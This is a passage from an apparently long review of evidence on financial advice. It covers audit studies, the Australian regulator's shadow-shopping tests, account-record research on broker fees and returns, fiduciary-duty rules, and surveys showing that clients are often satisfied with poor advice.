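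Planning firms attract clients who know less about finance, and surveys in Hong Kong find that women on average know less about it than men. Advisers at these firms may therefore assume that a woman is less likely to notice bad advice, and cater more freely to what she seems to want. If the advisers simply disliked confident women, the gap should have appeared at securities firms too. Its absence there supports the model, but this evidence comes from comparing two kinds of firm that also differ in size, services and clients.

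In this model, when clients cannot judge the quality of advice, advisers keep them by agreeing with them, so the wish to keep clients makes the advice worse. A high retention rate could then result from catering to clients. Bhattacharya and colleagues also cite two earlier publications that describe a similar pattern among women. Advisers spent less time with women than with men and offered them fewer products, yet women reported greater satisfaction with their advisers.

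In Boston, women received worse advice than men in some respects but probably better advice in others. Advisers were 21 percentage points less likely to recommend actively managed funds to women than to men, which probably saved women money. They were also less likely to ask women their age, their income or whether they had a workplace retirement plan, which they needed to know to give suitable advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that advisers also discouraged women from buying international funds and encouraged them to hold more cash. Whether women were better off overall depends on how one weighs lower costs against less diversification and lower expected growth.

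### What a single visit leaves out

Audit studies capture an adviser's first meeting with a stranger. An adviser might humour a new client's enthusiasm for technology shares to win the account, then spend the next year talking the client out of them. Bhattacharya and colleagues accept that advice might improve later, but point out that this could explain the gap between men and women only if advisers changed course more for women, and would still not explain why they treated women differently at first. In Boston, the refusals leave a related gap in the evidence. The visits could equally make the market look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the advisers who withheld specific advice gave paying clients better or worse advice than the others did.

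Auditors can describe the advice accurately, but they will not lose their savings if it is bad, so saying that they would return commits them to nothing. About 77% of the Boston auditors were women, and all had been to college. The same people made repeated visits, so the 284 answers are not independent. The researchers also chose how many visits used each portfolio, and real clients probably do not hold index funds in 17% of cases. The overall share of visits that ended with a recommendation of active funds therefore does not estimate what the average Boston client heard. The comparisons between portfolios are more reliable, because the researchers assigned the portfolios at random.

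An adviser who recognised an auditor might have behaved unusually well. To avoid detection, the Boston researchers varied the funds and the amounts, and spread the visits over five months. Only one adviser remarked on the exchange-traded funds (index funds that trade like shares) in the portfolio. If others were suspicious and kept quiet, ordinary clients probably received worse advice than the auditors recorded.

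The Boston researchers had to stop early because advisory firms were cutting staff, which made it almost impossible to arrange visits without sending auditors back to the same advisers. The visits began after the investment bank Bear Stearns got into trouble and ended shortly before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Only 49 visits involved the index portfolio, so the estimate that advisers were 28 percentage points less likely to encourage it has a wide margin of error, from about 7 points to about 50. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. Schoar's 2025 slides describe a larger sample of more than 450 visits in Boston and New York that included the same return-chasing and employer-stock portfolios.

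No auditor invested any money, so these studies have no record of what clients later earned. This matters less than it seems for judging the quality of the advice. The industries that Boston's return-chasing clients favoured lagged the American market by about 6.5 points a year over the following year and a half, which would have cost those clients between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. But that period included a financial crisis, and a bad result does not prove that the choice was poor, as a 2020 draft of *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* notes. Bhattacharya and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used later market-adjusted returns on the recommended securities.

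The missing records matter more for studying satisfaction. To learn whether clients value poor advice, researchers need people with their own savings at stake and an expert to grade the advice they receive. Some regulators have designed their tests this way.

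## Regulators' tests: client ratings against expert grades

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses the country's financial advisers, calls a test shadow shopping when experts grade the advice that real clients receive. ASIC published the results of three such tests between 2003 and 2012, and each time it also collected the clients' opinions. The last and best documented is *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012), or Report 279.

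### How the 2012 test worked

A research agency recruited people aged 50 to 69 who planned to seek retirement advice or had sought it in the previous 15 months, according to InvestSMART's *Shadow shoppers put planners in firing line* (2012), an article on an Australian investment website. Participants chose their advisers and decided what to ask. They paid for the advice themselves and received only a token sum from the agency, ASIC told senators in the Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2012). The 64 pieces of advice came from 36 licensed firms.

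Participants gave ASIC a copy of the advice and a form describing their circumstances, including how much risk they were willing to take. At least two ASIC analysts assessed each case. If they disagreed, the case went to a third analyst or to a 12-person group that included industry representatives, an official from the financial ombudsman and a consumer representative. This group had also helped ASIC write the grading benchmarks.

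According to ASIC (2012), the analysts graded two pieces of advice (3%) good, 58% adequate and 39% poor. The last two percentages work out at 37 and 25 cases. Poor advice broke the law, which required an adviser to have a reasonable basis for a recommendation. Adequate advice had strengths but also significant weaknesses in its strategy or products, and ranged from nearly good to nearly poor. Good advice met the benchmarks without such weaknesses.

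### What the advisers got wrong

Poor advice usually failed to meet needs the client had spelled out. One client wanted to know when they could afford to retire and on what income. The adviser made recommendations without considering the client's debts or mentioning that the plan left them out. In the speech *ASIC’s financial adviser work for 2012–13*, ASIC commissioner Kell (2012) said that several advisers had excluded topics in ways that could benefit themselves and significantly harmed the client. Such an adviser has an obvious reason to leave out debt, because money that pays off a loan cannot go into a financial product.

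Another client, with substantial savings and modest needs, asked for a less risky portfolio. The adviser recommended putting most of the money into shares and property, and the client believed the risk had gone down. In 11 cases, advisers assumed a different risk tolerance from the one on the client's form.

Advisers recommended new or replacement products in 57 of the 64 cases, and three-quarters of these recommendations were for products from the adviser's parent company. In 78% of all cases, advisers earned commissions or a percentage of the client's assets.

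Some clients could have spotted the faults in their own paperwork. Investor Daily's *When the wicked carried us away in captivity* (2012), an opinion piece about the report, describes one document that explained how lower fees could lead to more money in retirement. But it also showed that the advice would leave the clients tens of thousands of dollars worse off, in a product with fewer features and ten times the annual fee. Another described the consequences of replacing an investment the client did not own, because the adviser had pasted in text from someone else's plan.

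### At least 16 clients rated poor advice as good

After receiving the advice, 86% of the clients rated it good, 5% rated it poor and about 81% said they trusted it a lot, according to a separate InvestSMART article. Out of 64 people, that is 55, 3 and 52 respectively.

These totals do not say how the 25 clients with poor advice rated it, but they do set a minimum. Only 9 clients did not rate their advice good. Even if all 9 had received poor advice, the other 16 clients with poor advice must have rated it good:

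55 + 25 − 64 = 16

At least 64% of the 25 clients with poor advice therefore thought it was good. By the same reasoning, at least 13 of them trusted it a lot. Only three clients rated their advice poor, so at least 22 of the 25 did not.

The figure of 16 is a minimum, which assumes that clients' ratings matched the experts' grades as closely as the totals allow. If the ratings were unrelated to the grades, about 21 or 22 of the 25 clients who received poor advice would have rated it good. Each client who received adequate or good advice but did not rate it good would raise the minimum by one. The true figure is probably above 16, because some clients who received better advice rated it lower than others rated poor advice. Kell attributed these lower ratings to advisers telling clients unwelcome things, such as that they needed to control their debts, save more and work for longer.

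Advisers can therefore lose approval by being honest about a client's prospects. About 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement, a subject on which advisers would often have to give bad news.

### How well the finding holds up

With only 64 people in the sample, the true share of poor advice could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 51%, even if they had been chosen at random from all clients seeking retirement advice. People who agree to show their advice to a regulator may also be unusually happy with it, which would inflate the ratings. Advisers, however, had some warning, because ASIC (2011) had announced the study publicly. The minimum of 16 holds for these participants however they were chosen, but the share of satisfied clients could be different elsewhere.

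The grades also depended on judgement. Money Management's *ASIC shadow shop results highly preliminary* reported that ASIC had graded 61% of the advice adequate in preliminary results released in January 2012. That is 39 cases, compared with 37 in the final report, so two cases seem to have moved from adequate to poor. On the January grades, at least 14 of the 23 clients with poor advice would have been satisfied.

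Comparing the 86% of clients who rated their advice good with the 3% of cases that ASIC graded good exaggerates the gap. Clients probably used "good" to mean they were happy with the advice, whereas the analysts used it for advice that met demanding benchmarks. Counting adequate advice as a success raises the analysts' figure to 61% and narrows the gap from 83 percentage points to 25. The minimum of 16 does not change, because it depends only on which advice was poor, and the analysts judged that against a legal requirement rather than an ideal.

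Another objection is that the analysts read documents while the clients judged an experience. An adviser may have explained in a meeting what the document left out, or reassured a worried client. But the client who was reassured because they thought their portfolio had become safer was mistaken.

### The 2006 test of pension advice

A larger ASIC test directly measured satisfaction among clients who had received bad advice. It covered advice on superannuation, Australia's system of retirement savings. *Conducting the shadow shop* (Fielding, 2006) describes the method. An agency telephoned 19,000 randomly chosen households and found 1,192 people who qualified and were willing to take part. It paid them $200 each, and 306 supplied usable examples of advice. Participants chose their own advisers, and 59% went to an adviser or firm they already used.

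ASIC's reviewers assessed only whether the advice complied with the law. They worked from detailed checklists and gave advisers the benefit of the doubt, and managers rechecked every negative assessment. ASIC's *Survey finds quality of advice on super still needs improvement* (2006) reported that 16% of the advice was not reasonable and a further 3% probably was not. Unreasonable advice was three to six times more common when the adviser had a conflict of interest.

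Among clients who received clearly unreasonable advice from licensed advisers, 85% (roughly 40 people) were satisfied with it, according to an ASIC submission quoted in Investor Daily's *Financial planners set for advice blow* (2012). This is close to the 86% who rated their advice good in the later test, but the two tests worded the question differently and used different standards for bad advice.

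Industry leaders drew a different conclusion from the clients' satisfaction. Kelly (2006), in *Industry stakeholders welcome ASIC’s verdict*, quoted the head of a trade association who called the finding that only 5% of clients were dissatisfied "a dramatic improvement" on 2003. But ASIC had also found that clients could rarely detect bad advice. If so, a low rate of dissatisfaction is weak evidence of good advice, because most people who received unreasonable advice were satisfied.

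### Clients who could compare three plans

Clients' ratings did have some connection with the experts' grades in ASIC's *Survey on the quality of financial planning advice* (2003), run jointly with the Australian Consumers Association. Each of 53 volunteers asked three advisers for a comprehensive plan. The organisers chose the advisers and paid any upfront fees. The volunteers received 124 plans, which scored an average of 54 out of 100.

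Plans that clients rated below 4.5 out of 10 scored an average of 48 from the judges, and those rated above 6.5 averaged 58. But client satisfaction made up 8% of the total score. If the two groups' average ratings were 3 and 8, for example, satisfaction alone would account for 4 of the 10 points between them. The other 6 points would be a modest difference, since a single grade such as "borderline" or "OK" covered ten points.

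The 2003 volunteers were also harder to please than the clients in the later tests. Their satisfaction averaged 6.1 out of 10, and they rated it good or excellent for only 49% of plans. This was perhaps partly because they could compare three answers to the same question, which clients rarely can. ASIC found that volunteers were baffled when the plans recommended quite different things without explaining why. One wrote, "I now have 3 plans, who can explain them to me?" The volunteers also weren't paying the upfront fees, so they had less reason to persuade themselves that the money had been well spent. Even so, many missed shortcomings that the judges found.

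Those shortcomings included high costs. Only one of the 124 plans recommended an index fund, and no adviser recommended switching to a low-cost, non-profit pension fund. Plans scored an average of 48 when advisers were paid only by commission, 56 when they were paid only by fees, and 58 when they were paid by both, so commissions did not always go with worse advice.

### How far to trust the graders

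Expert grades are only useful if different experts would give similar ones. The 2003 test used nine judges in three panels, each with two experienced financial planners and a compliance specialist. All three panels first marked the same six plans and met to discuss them, and their views did not differ widely. Three judges then marked each remaining plan on a long list of items. ASIC averaged their marks and adjusted for panels that were slightly more generous. The industry's professional association had nominated five of the judges, so it is hard to attribute the low marks to the regulator's prejudice.

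To check whether the judges had been too demanding, ASIC also rescored the plans without items that some clients might not need, such as insurance and estate planning. Scores changed by 3 points at most, and all 8 plans whose grades changed were downgraded.

Grading rules can still produce results that a client would find odd. Six plans in 2003 scored between 46 and 58, enough for borderline or OK, but ASIC downgraded them to poor because the adviser had not provided a required guide to the firm's services and charges, an omission that might reasonably not matter to a client. Experts can grade any written recommendation, including one from an AI assistant, but readers need to know what the grade measures before they compare it with satisfaction.

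ASIC's tests also used different standards and samples, so they do not show whether advice improved or worsened over the years.

| ASIC test | What experts graded | Standard | Share that failed | Client opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 124 comprehensive plans | Good practice, consumer expectations and the law | 27% poor or very poor | A rating of each plan |
| 2006 | 306 examples of pension advice | The law | 16%, plus 3% that probably failed | Satisfaction with the advice |
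| 2012 | 64 examples of retirement advice | Quality benchmarks | 39% poor | Rated quality and trust |
| 2025 | 100 files chosen for risk | The duty to act in the client's best interests | 62% did not show compliance | None reported |

### Tests without clients' ratings

Britain's financial regulator used mystery shoppers to test banks' investment advice in 2013, and Canadian regulators used them to test advisers in 2015. Like academic audits, such tests can show how advisers behave but not whether real clients are satisfied with bad advice.

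ASIC (2025) reviewed 100 client files in which advisers had recommended setting up a self-managed super fund, a private pension fund that its members run themselves. In 62 files, the advisers did not show that they had met their duty to act in the client's best interests, and 27 files raised significant concerns about harm to the client. ASIC chose files where it saw a higher risk of bad advice, so 62% is not an estimate for the whole market.

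ASIC's announcement of the review includes no client ratings, although this kind of advice would be a good test of catering to clients. People often set up these funds because they expect more control over their savings, and ASIC warned advisers against acting as "order-takers". A client who gets the fund they asked for may well be pleased, whether or not it suits them.

Of the 100 files, 47 had records that the advice was checked before it reached the client. ASIC still found that 33 of those 47 did not show compliance. ASIC selected risky files, so these figures do not measure how often such checks fail, but they show that an expert's approval can be unreliable, particularly when the expert works for the firm selling the advice.

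## Account records: what advised clients earn after fees

Audit studies and regulators' tests assess advice at the time the adviser gives it. Banks, brokerages and retirement plans keep records of what real clients then did with their own money and what their accounts earned, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of people over more than a decade. But these records can't show what the same clients would have earned without an adviser. Researchers have to choose a comparison, and their conclusions about advice depend heavily on that choice.

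### Funds sold by brokers

Some American mutual funds reach investors through brokers, while others sell directly to the public. Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano (2009), in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Brokers in the Mutual Fund Industry*, compared the two kinds from 1996 to 2004. Except among foreign share funds, the broker-sold funds had lower risk-adjusted returns even before the researchers subtracted distribution costs, which pay for selling the fund. Those costs were therefore not the only reason that investors in broker-sold funds earned less.

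Brokers might instead have helped by moving clients' money between types of investment at the right times, but the researchers found that money in broker-sold funds was moved no more skillfully than money in other funds. They considered that brokers may provide substantial benefits that returns do not capture, that brokers' interests may conflict with their clients', or that both may be true.

Data on funds cannot show which explanation matters more, or what the brokers' clients would have done without a broker. Some might have bought a better fund directly, and others might have left their money in the bank.

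### Dominated bonds

Another weakness of comparing funds is that two funds are rarely identical. Two funds might track the same 500 American companies, with one charging 0.17% a year and the other 2.28%, a difference of $211 a year on $10,000. Even then, Egan (2019) warns in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, some buyers may value other features of the expensive fund. Egan therefore looked for a product simple enough to rank beyond dispute, and chose one-year reverse convertible bonds issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012.

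The buyer of a reverse convertible lends money to a bank for a year at a fixed interest rate. At the end of the year, the bank repays the full sum unless a named company's share price has fallen below a set level, in which case the buyer receives a fixed number of that company's shares instead. Suppose a bank issues two such bonds on the same day, tied to the same company on the same terms, except that one pays 9% and the other 11%. The 9% bond is a dominated product because $10,000 invested in it earns $200 less, whatever happens to the shares.

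Egan found that such pairs of bonds were on sale at the same time and that investors often bought the worse one, which typically earned brokers twice as much. Egan's 2014 draft put the difference in the broker's fee at 1.12 percentage points, or $112 on a $10,000 sale, and reported that investors bought more of the expensive bonds than of the cheap ones.

The bank that issues the bond pays the broker's fee, so a buyer comparing two bonds with the same terms has no reason to care which one earns the broker more. If sales still rise with the fee, the broker's preferences must explain the increase. Mutual fund investors bear the fees that fund commissions, so a higher commission affects both the investor and the broker, and its effect on sales is harder to interpret.

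Buyers of reverse convertibles typically have household incomes above $100,000 and a net worth of at least $250,000. Egan's explanation is that finding and comparing bonds takes effort, and clients who leave the search to a broker see the bonds the broker has a reason to show them. This fits the theory that advisers mislead clients better than the theory that they make sincere mistakes, because a broker who knows about both bonds cannot honestly believe that the 9% bond will beat the 11% one. However, the evidence covers only a small part of the market and does not show whether the buyers would have done better or worse without a broker.

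### Clients who would otherwise hold cash

Canadian households without an adviser held 57% of their financial assets in cash, compared with 37% for advised households, according to *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014). The paper used a survey of about 1,000 households a month. Cash here means bank accounts and money market funds, which invest in very safe short-term debt.

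Advised households were also richer and better educated, so they might have taken more risk even without advice. To separate the effect of advice from that of clients' own traits, the researchers used a change in regulation. From February 2001, mutual fund dealers and their advisers outside Quebec had to register with a new body, meet financial requirements and undergo training. After the regulator published draft rules in June 2000, households outside Quebec became roughly 10% less likely to use an adviser, compared with those in Quebec. The change did not come from clients' own choices, so any accompanying fall in risky investments was probably due to the loss of advice.

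The calculation divides the fall in the average share of savings in risky investments by the fall in the share of households with an adviser. Suppose the rule left 5 households in 100 without an adviser, and the average share of savings in risky investments across all 100 fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the other 95 did not change, those 5 must have cut their share by an average of 30 points. The researchers' estimate was also 30 points. It applies to households whose use of an adviser depended on how many advisers were available. The effect on clients who would have had an adviser regardless may be smaller or larger.

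Foerster and colleagues then calculated what this move into shares was worth. If shares earn 6 points a year more than cash, moving 30% of a portfolio into shares raises its expected return by 1.8 points. But the average client paid nearly 2.7% a year in total fees, about 1.7 points more than the cost of a life-cycle fund, a single fund that reduces risk as the investor gets older. That left the client with a gain of about 0.1 points, or C$100 a year on C$100,000, for taking the risk of an extra C$30,000 in shares. A client who would otherwise have paid no fees ends up 0.9 points a year behind, because the full 2.7% is an added cost.

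Other unadvised people make the opposite mistake and trade too much. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite earlier research showing that frequent trading significantly harms individual investors' returns. For a saver who would otherwise buy and sell every month, an adviser who charges 2.5% for a portfolio that rarely changes might look like good value.

### A retirement plan that dropped its brokers

Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, argue that broker clients should not be compared with people who choose to invest alone, because those people probably know more about investing. The right comparison is with people who want advice and cannot get it. If Z is some feature of a portfolio, such as its yearly return, the effect of advice is

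E(Z | wants advice and gets it) − E(Z | wants advice and does not get it)

where E means the average. Account records supply the first average. To measure the second properly, a researcher would have to withhold advice from randomly chosen people who wanted it, which American law does not allow retirement plan providers to do.

Until October 2007, new members of the retirement plan for Oregon's public universities could invest through a provider whose brokers gave advice in person, or through one that left them to choose from a menu of funds. In November 2007, the plan closed the broker option to new members and added a provider whose default investment was a target-date fund, also called a life-cycle fund.

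Chalmers and Reuter first found that younger, lower-paid and less educated staff were more likely to choose brokers, while staff in economics departments and business schools were less likely to. They used traits like these to predict each person's demand for a broker. Among the quarter of members with the highest predicted demand, 39.2% had chosen the broker option, compared with 14.8% of the quarter with the lowest.

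They then used the same method to predict demand for brokers among staff who joined after the brokers had gone. Of those with the highest predicted demand, 47.5% put their money in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% of those with the lowest. Many people who would have used a broker evidently chose a single ready-made fund instead, so the researchers used target-date funds to estimate what earlier broker clients would have earned without advice.

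In a longer draft under the same title, Chalmers and Reuter (2018) reported that broker clients earned an average of 1.85% a year after fees from 1999 to 2009, while target-date funds matched to their ages earned 4.83%. Some of this gap was luck, because the target-date funds happened to hold fewer shares early in the period and more towards the end. After adjusting for risk, the researchers found that clients trailed by 2.11 percentage points a year. Broker fees, which averaged 0.90% a year, accounted for nearly half of that. The rest came from the underlying investments. The target-date funds were not unusually cheap, since they invested in actively managed funds.

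Reuter (2015) also testified to the US Department of Labor that the Oregon brokers' clients had invested heavily in the options that paid brokers the highest annual commissions. The pattern was especially strong among options that held the same kind of shares or bonds, where a client's needs could hardly explain the choice.

The plan's records also include members who chose to invest without a broker, so researchers can see how the result changes with the comparison group.

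| Average, 1999–2009 | Broker clients | Members who invested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return after fees, compared with target-date funds for their age | 2.98 points lower | 1.65 points lower |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 3.81% | 2.56% |
| Standard deviation for the matching target-date funds | 3.38% | 3.50% |

Broker clients trailed colleagues who invested alone by about 1.3 percentage points a year, less than half the amount by which they trailed target-date funds. About 10% of the members who invested alone had left their money in the default money market fund, which lowered both their risk and their returns.

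Broker clients look even better compared with similar people who went without advice when the only default was a money market fund. Among members with high predicted demand for a broker, those who used one took considerably more market risk than those who did not. This supports the peace-of-mind theory's central assumption that a trusted adviser helps nervous people to invest. Chalmers and Reuter conclude that if Oregon had dropped the brokers without adding target-date funds, people who wanted advice would probably have held much safer portfolios and might have been worse off. They found that conflicted advice was worse than none when target-date funds were available.

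As a further check, the researchers compared members with high predicted demand who joined shortly before and shortly after the change. Those who joined after it, without access to brokers, earned more in 2009 for each unit of risk. The gap persisted when they left out everyone who bought a target-date fund. One year is a short test, and 2009 was unusual because markets were recovering from the financial crisis. The study also covers only advice about where to invest. The employer made all the contributions, so brokers could not help anyone save more.

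### Portfolios that follow the adviser

High fees might be worth paying if advisers tailored each portfolio to the client. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this in the published version of their Canadian study (2017), using the records of more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients at four financial institutions. The records included each client's age, income, occupation, financial knowledge, investment horizon and risk tolerance, all of which should affect how much to invest in shares.

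Advisers adjusted portfolios to clients' risk tolerance to some extent. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% of their money in risky investments, and the most tolerant about 80%. But all the client traits together explained only 12% of the variation between clients in that share. When the researchers added the identity of the adviser, the figure rose to 30%. A client whose adviser was at the 75th percentile for risk held 20 percentage points more in risky investments than one whose adviser was at the 25th percentile. For a client with C$100,000, that is a difference of C$20,000.

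Foerster and colleagues tested whether clients of the same adviser hold similar portfolios only because cautious clients choose cautious advisers. They looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from the mix common among the old adviser's clients and towards the mix common among the new adviser's. Their attitude to risk presumably had not changed when they lost their adviser, which suggests that the new adviser caused the shift.

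Advised portfolios in this version cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than life-cycle funds, which set risk by age alone. Clients who have answered an adviser's questions about their goals and tolerance for risk have some reason to believe the resulting portfolio is personal to them, and most could not tell that the adviser's other clients held similar portfolios.

### Advisers' own money

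Linnainmaa and colleagues found that Canadian advisers invest their own savings much as they invest their clients', using records of more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. The average expense ratio was 2.44% for the funds advisers held and 2.35% for those their clients held. After fees and an adjustment for risk, both groups trailed the market by about 3 percentage points a year. In a 2018 draft, the researchers reported that clients had just 1.5% of their money in index funds or target-date funds and advisers 1.2%, although more than half of the 100 largest Canadian fund companies offered an index fund.

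The researchers ran several tests, which suggest that advisers do not buy expensive funds just to be able to tell clients "I own this myself". Advisers with large personal portfolios relative to their clients' resembled their clients more closely, even though a pretence would have cost them more. Advisers who were pretending would also be expected to choose better funds when investing only for themselves. But the funds that advisers bought only for themselves were even worse, and they would have earned 0.75 points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

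More than 400 advisers in the records stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept an account with their firm. They continued to buy actively managed funds with good recent results, and the funds were as expensive as before compared with others of the same type. Some advisers had been clients of the firms before they became advisers and already invested this way, so it seems unlikely that the firms taught them to.

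Clients who reported moderate or high financial knowledge paid slightly higher fees than those who reported low knowledge, which counts against the idea that advisers give their worst advice to people who will not notice.

These results fit the theory that advisers and clients share the same mistakes, but they do not rule out conflicts of interest. The two firms handled about 5% of the money in their part of the industry, and some of their advisers may have been cynical. The researchers also accept that a firm can profit by hiring sincere believers in expensive funds, but they doubt that this happened here, because the firms screened advisers only by checking their licences. The advisers were independent franchisees, so their survival depended on attracting and keeping clients.

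Better advisers did not have more clients. When the researchers ranked advisers by the performance of their own portfolios, clients of the top tenth earned about 1.6 percentage points a year more than clients of the bottom tenth, a large difference. But the advisers with the most clients were in the middle of the ranking, and advisers who bought expensive or poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers.

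### Help with saving

Advisers can also affect how much people save and where they keep their savings, which a comparison of investment returns leaves out. Schmid, Hoechle and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Advice and Retirement Savings*, found that advisers persuaded clients to use tax-advantaged retirement accounts and particularly promoted retirement funds over retirement savings accounts. The money clients invested this way earned more after tax than it would have in plausible alternatives, and the researchers found no sign that clients cut their other savings or ran short of cash as a result.

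Tax benefits can outweigh high fees. If a tax break is worth 20% of a contribution and tax on withdrawal takes back half of that benefit, the remaining 10% would cover an extra fee of 1% a year for about ten years.

The same four researchers had earlier found a less favourable result about choosing shares. *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) used records from a large retail bank to classify each trade as advised or independent. It compared the two kinds of trade by the same person, which avoids the problem that advised and unadvised people differ. Advised trades performed worse, although advisers did reduce some of their clients' common mistakes. An adviser who is bad at picking shares can therefore still be useful to a client who would otherwise have missed a tax break.

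The greater wealth of advised people is much weaker evidence that advice helps. Advised households in the Canadian survey had average financial assets of C$91,700, about twice the C$46,200 of unadvised households. But they also earned about a third more, and advisers paid a percentage of assets have good reason to look for clients who already have some. To show that advice built the wealth, a researcher would need a comparison like the one between Quebec and the rest of Canada, in which something other than the household's circumstances determined who had an adviser.

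### Clients who return after a gain

Uhr (2025), in *When Financial Advice Leads to Positive Performance*, also uses account records, but studies which clients come back for more advice, not whether advice raises returns. Uhr examined calls between 10,063 clients of a German brokerage and its advisers from 2005 to 2015. Clients whose first recommendations had made money were 2.1 times as likely to arrange a second meeting as those whose first recommendations had lost money.

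The setting removed most of the usual reasons for bad advice. According to Aarhus University's *How we react to financial advice*, the bank assigned clients to advisers at random, charged nothing for the calls and paid no commissions, and the advisers worked from a list of investments the bank had compiled. Clients' first results therefore probably differed more because of timing and which recommendations they followed than because some had better advisers. Clients still treated a gain as evidence about the advice.

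Clients were also almost twice as likely to seek advice after gains on investments they had chosen without the adviser's help, so at least some of the demand for advice came from a good mood or renewed interest in the portfolio. Uhr suggests that clients would learn more from information about diversification and risk, which they can check at the time of the recommendation. A client's return is therefore weak evidence of good advice, even when the adviser has no conflict of interest.

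### When incentives changed

Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling expensive variable annuities. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimated that sales of variable annuities responded about four times as strongly to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. In 2016, the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, and insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones.

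Total annuity sales declined too, so some people who would have bought an expensive annuity presumably bought none. Whether they gained depends on what they did with the money. The researchers estimated that investors benefited on average, even under conservative assumptions. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, the industry had predicted that brokers would no longer be able to serve people with modest savings, but Egan said the researchers had found no evidence of this. The annuity industry's trade association disagreed with the researchers' conclusion.

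The federal rule did not survive, but American states already differed in how strictly they treated brokers. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compared states whose courts had ruled that brokers were fiduciaries with states where brokers had to meet only the industry's ordinary standards. The paper used the sales records of one large annuity company.

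In a draft, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) reported that fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year and reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. A stricter duty could reduce entry simply by adding paperwork and legal bills, which would drive firms out without making the others any better. It could also make bad advice more expensive to give, because clients can sue over it. They found evidence of both effects. Their simulations suggest that making the duty still stricter would keep improving advice but leave fewer firms.

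Better incentives do little for clients who ignore the advice. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2011) found that offering unbiased advice to German retail investors did not help them, because they did not listen to it. The researchers concluded that clients need access to unbiased advice to benefit, but that access alone is not enough.

### The $17 billion estimate

In 2015, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that eliminating conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. This figure is usually quoted with a $17 billion yearly cost of conflicts, as in ideas42's *Redefining “Suitable” Financial Advice* (2018). Together, the two numbers imply that conflicted advice affects about $1.7 trillion of savings.

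The estimate compares conflicted advice with unconflicted advice. Evidence that some clients would hold cash without an adviser therefore does not refute it, because an unconflicted adviser could also persuade them to invest. That evidence matters if a rule against conflicts would leave people without any adviser.

The account records show larger gaps. Broker clients in Oregon trailed target-date funds by about 2 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk, and Canadian clients paid 1.5 percentage points more than the cost of life-cycle funds. But these funds need no adviser, and even an honest adviser has to charge for their time. That charge would account for part of each gap, so neither figure measures the cost of conflicts of interest alone.

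The most serious criticism comes from Linnainmaa and colleagues, who argue that ending conflicts of interest would save less than policymakers hope because many advisers believe in the expensive funds they recommend. When they credited advisers' commissions back to clients' portfolios, the gap with the market shrank from about 3.2 percentage points a year to 2.3. Commissions therefore accounted for roughly one point, close to the Council's figure, but clients would get that point back only if fund companies stopped charging for commissions and advisers worked for nothing.

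The most direct evidence on the effect of a rule is the 0.25-point gain from fiduciary duty. Across the whole $1.7 trillion, that gain would be worth about $4 billion a year. This figure extrapolates far from one annuity company's results, and the fiduciary duty in that case left commissions in place, so a complete ban might achieve more. One percentage point is a believable estimate of what conflicted advice costs savers, but it is probably too high as a forecast of what a rule against it would save them.

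## Surveys and departures: what clients value and when they leave

Account records show what clients earned, but not what they thought of their advisers or why they stayed. Surveys provide some of that information, and data on where clients move their money help check whether they act on what they tell researchers. Most clients say they are satisfied, and many stay for years, but many are also wrong or unsure about what they pay and what they get for it.

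### How satisfied clients are

Some of the best evidence comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which surveys adults at randomly chosen addresses and has no advice to sell. Its *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) included 1,024 people who had received regulated advice about investments, pensions or retirement in the previous 12 months. The FCA asked them, "Overall, how satisfied were you with your adviser/firm?" On a scale from 0 to 10, 45% answered 9 or 10, down from 54% in 2020. Another 36% answered 7 or 8, and 16% answered 6 or lower. Trust was a little higher than satisfaction, with 53% answering 9 or 10.

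An older American survey found similar approval. *Investor and Industry Perspectives on Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* (Hung, Clancy and colleagues, 2008), a RAND report commissioned by the SEC, covers 654 households surveyed in late 2007. These households were richer and better educated than average. Among those who described an individual adviser, 75% trusted the adviser to act in their best interest. The same share agreed that they were "very satisfied" with the service, and only 9% disagreed. Oddly, three times as many people disagreed strongly as disagreed mildly, so a few may have read the scale backwards.

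The same households said in their own words what they liked and disliked about their advisers. They praised 235 advisers, 80 of them for availability or attentiveness and 74 for personality or a good relationship. Only 24 comments concerned performance and 8 concerned cost. Households disliked something about 109 advisers, and described 38 of them as hard to reach or inattentive, 10 as too expensive and 6 as performing badly.

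Advisers would therefore probably improve their ratings more by phoning clients often than by moving them into cheaper funds. This may help explain why so many clients in ASIC's tests approved of poor advice.

The FCA surveyed 274 people who had at least £100,000 and used a large wealth management firm, which trades for clients without asking permission each time. It asked whether their portfolio's performance justified the fees, especially compared with alternatives such as index funds. Half thought it did, 10% thought it did not, and the other 41% were unsure or had not compared the alternatives. Yet 79% of the whole group rated their satisfaction at 7 or more, so at least 29% were satisfied without believing that performance justified the fees. Some of them may value the convenience or the reassurance, and others may never have thought about index funds.

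### What clients think they pay

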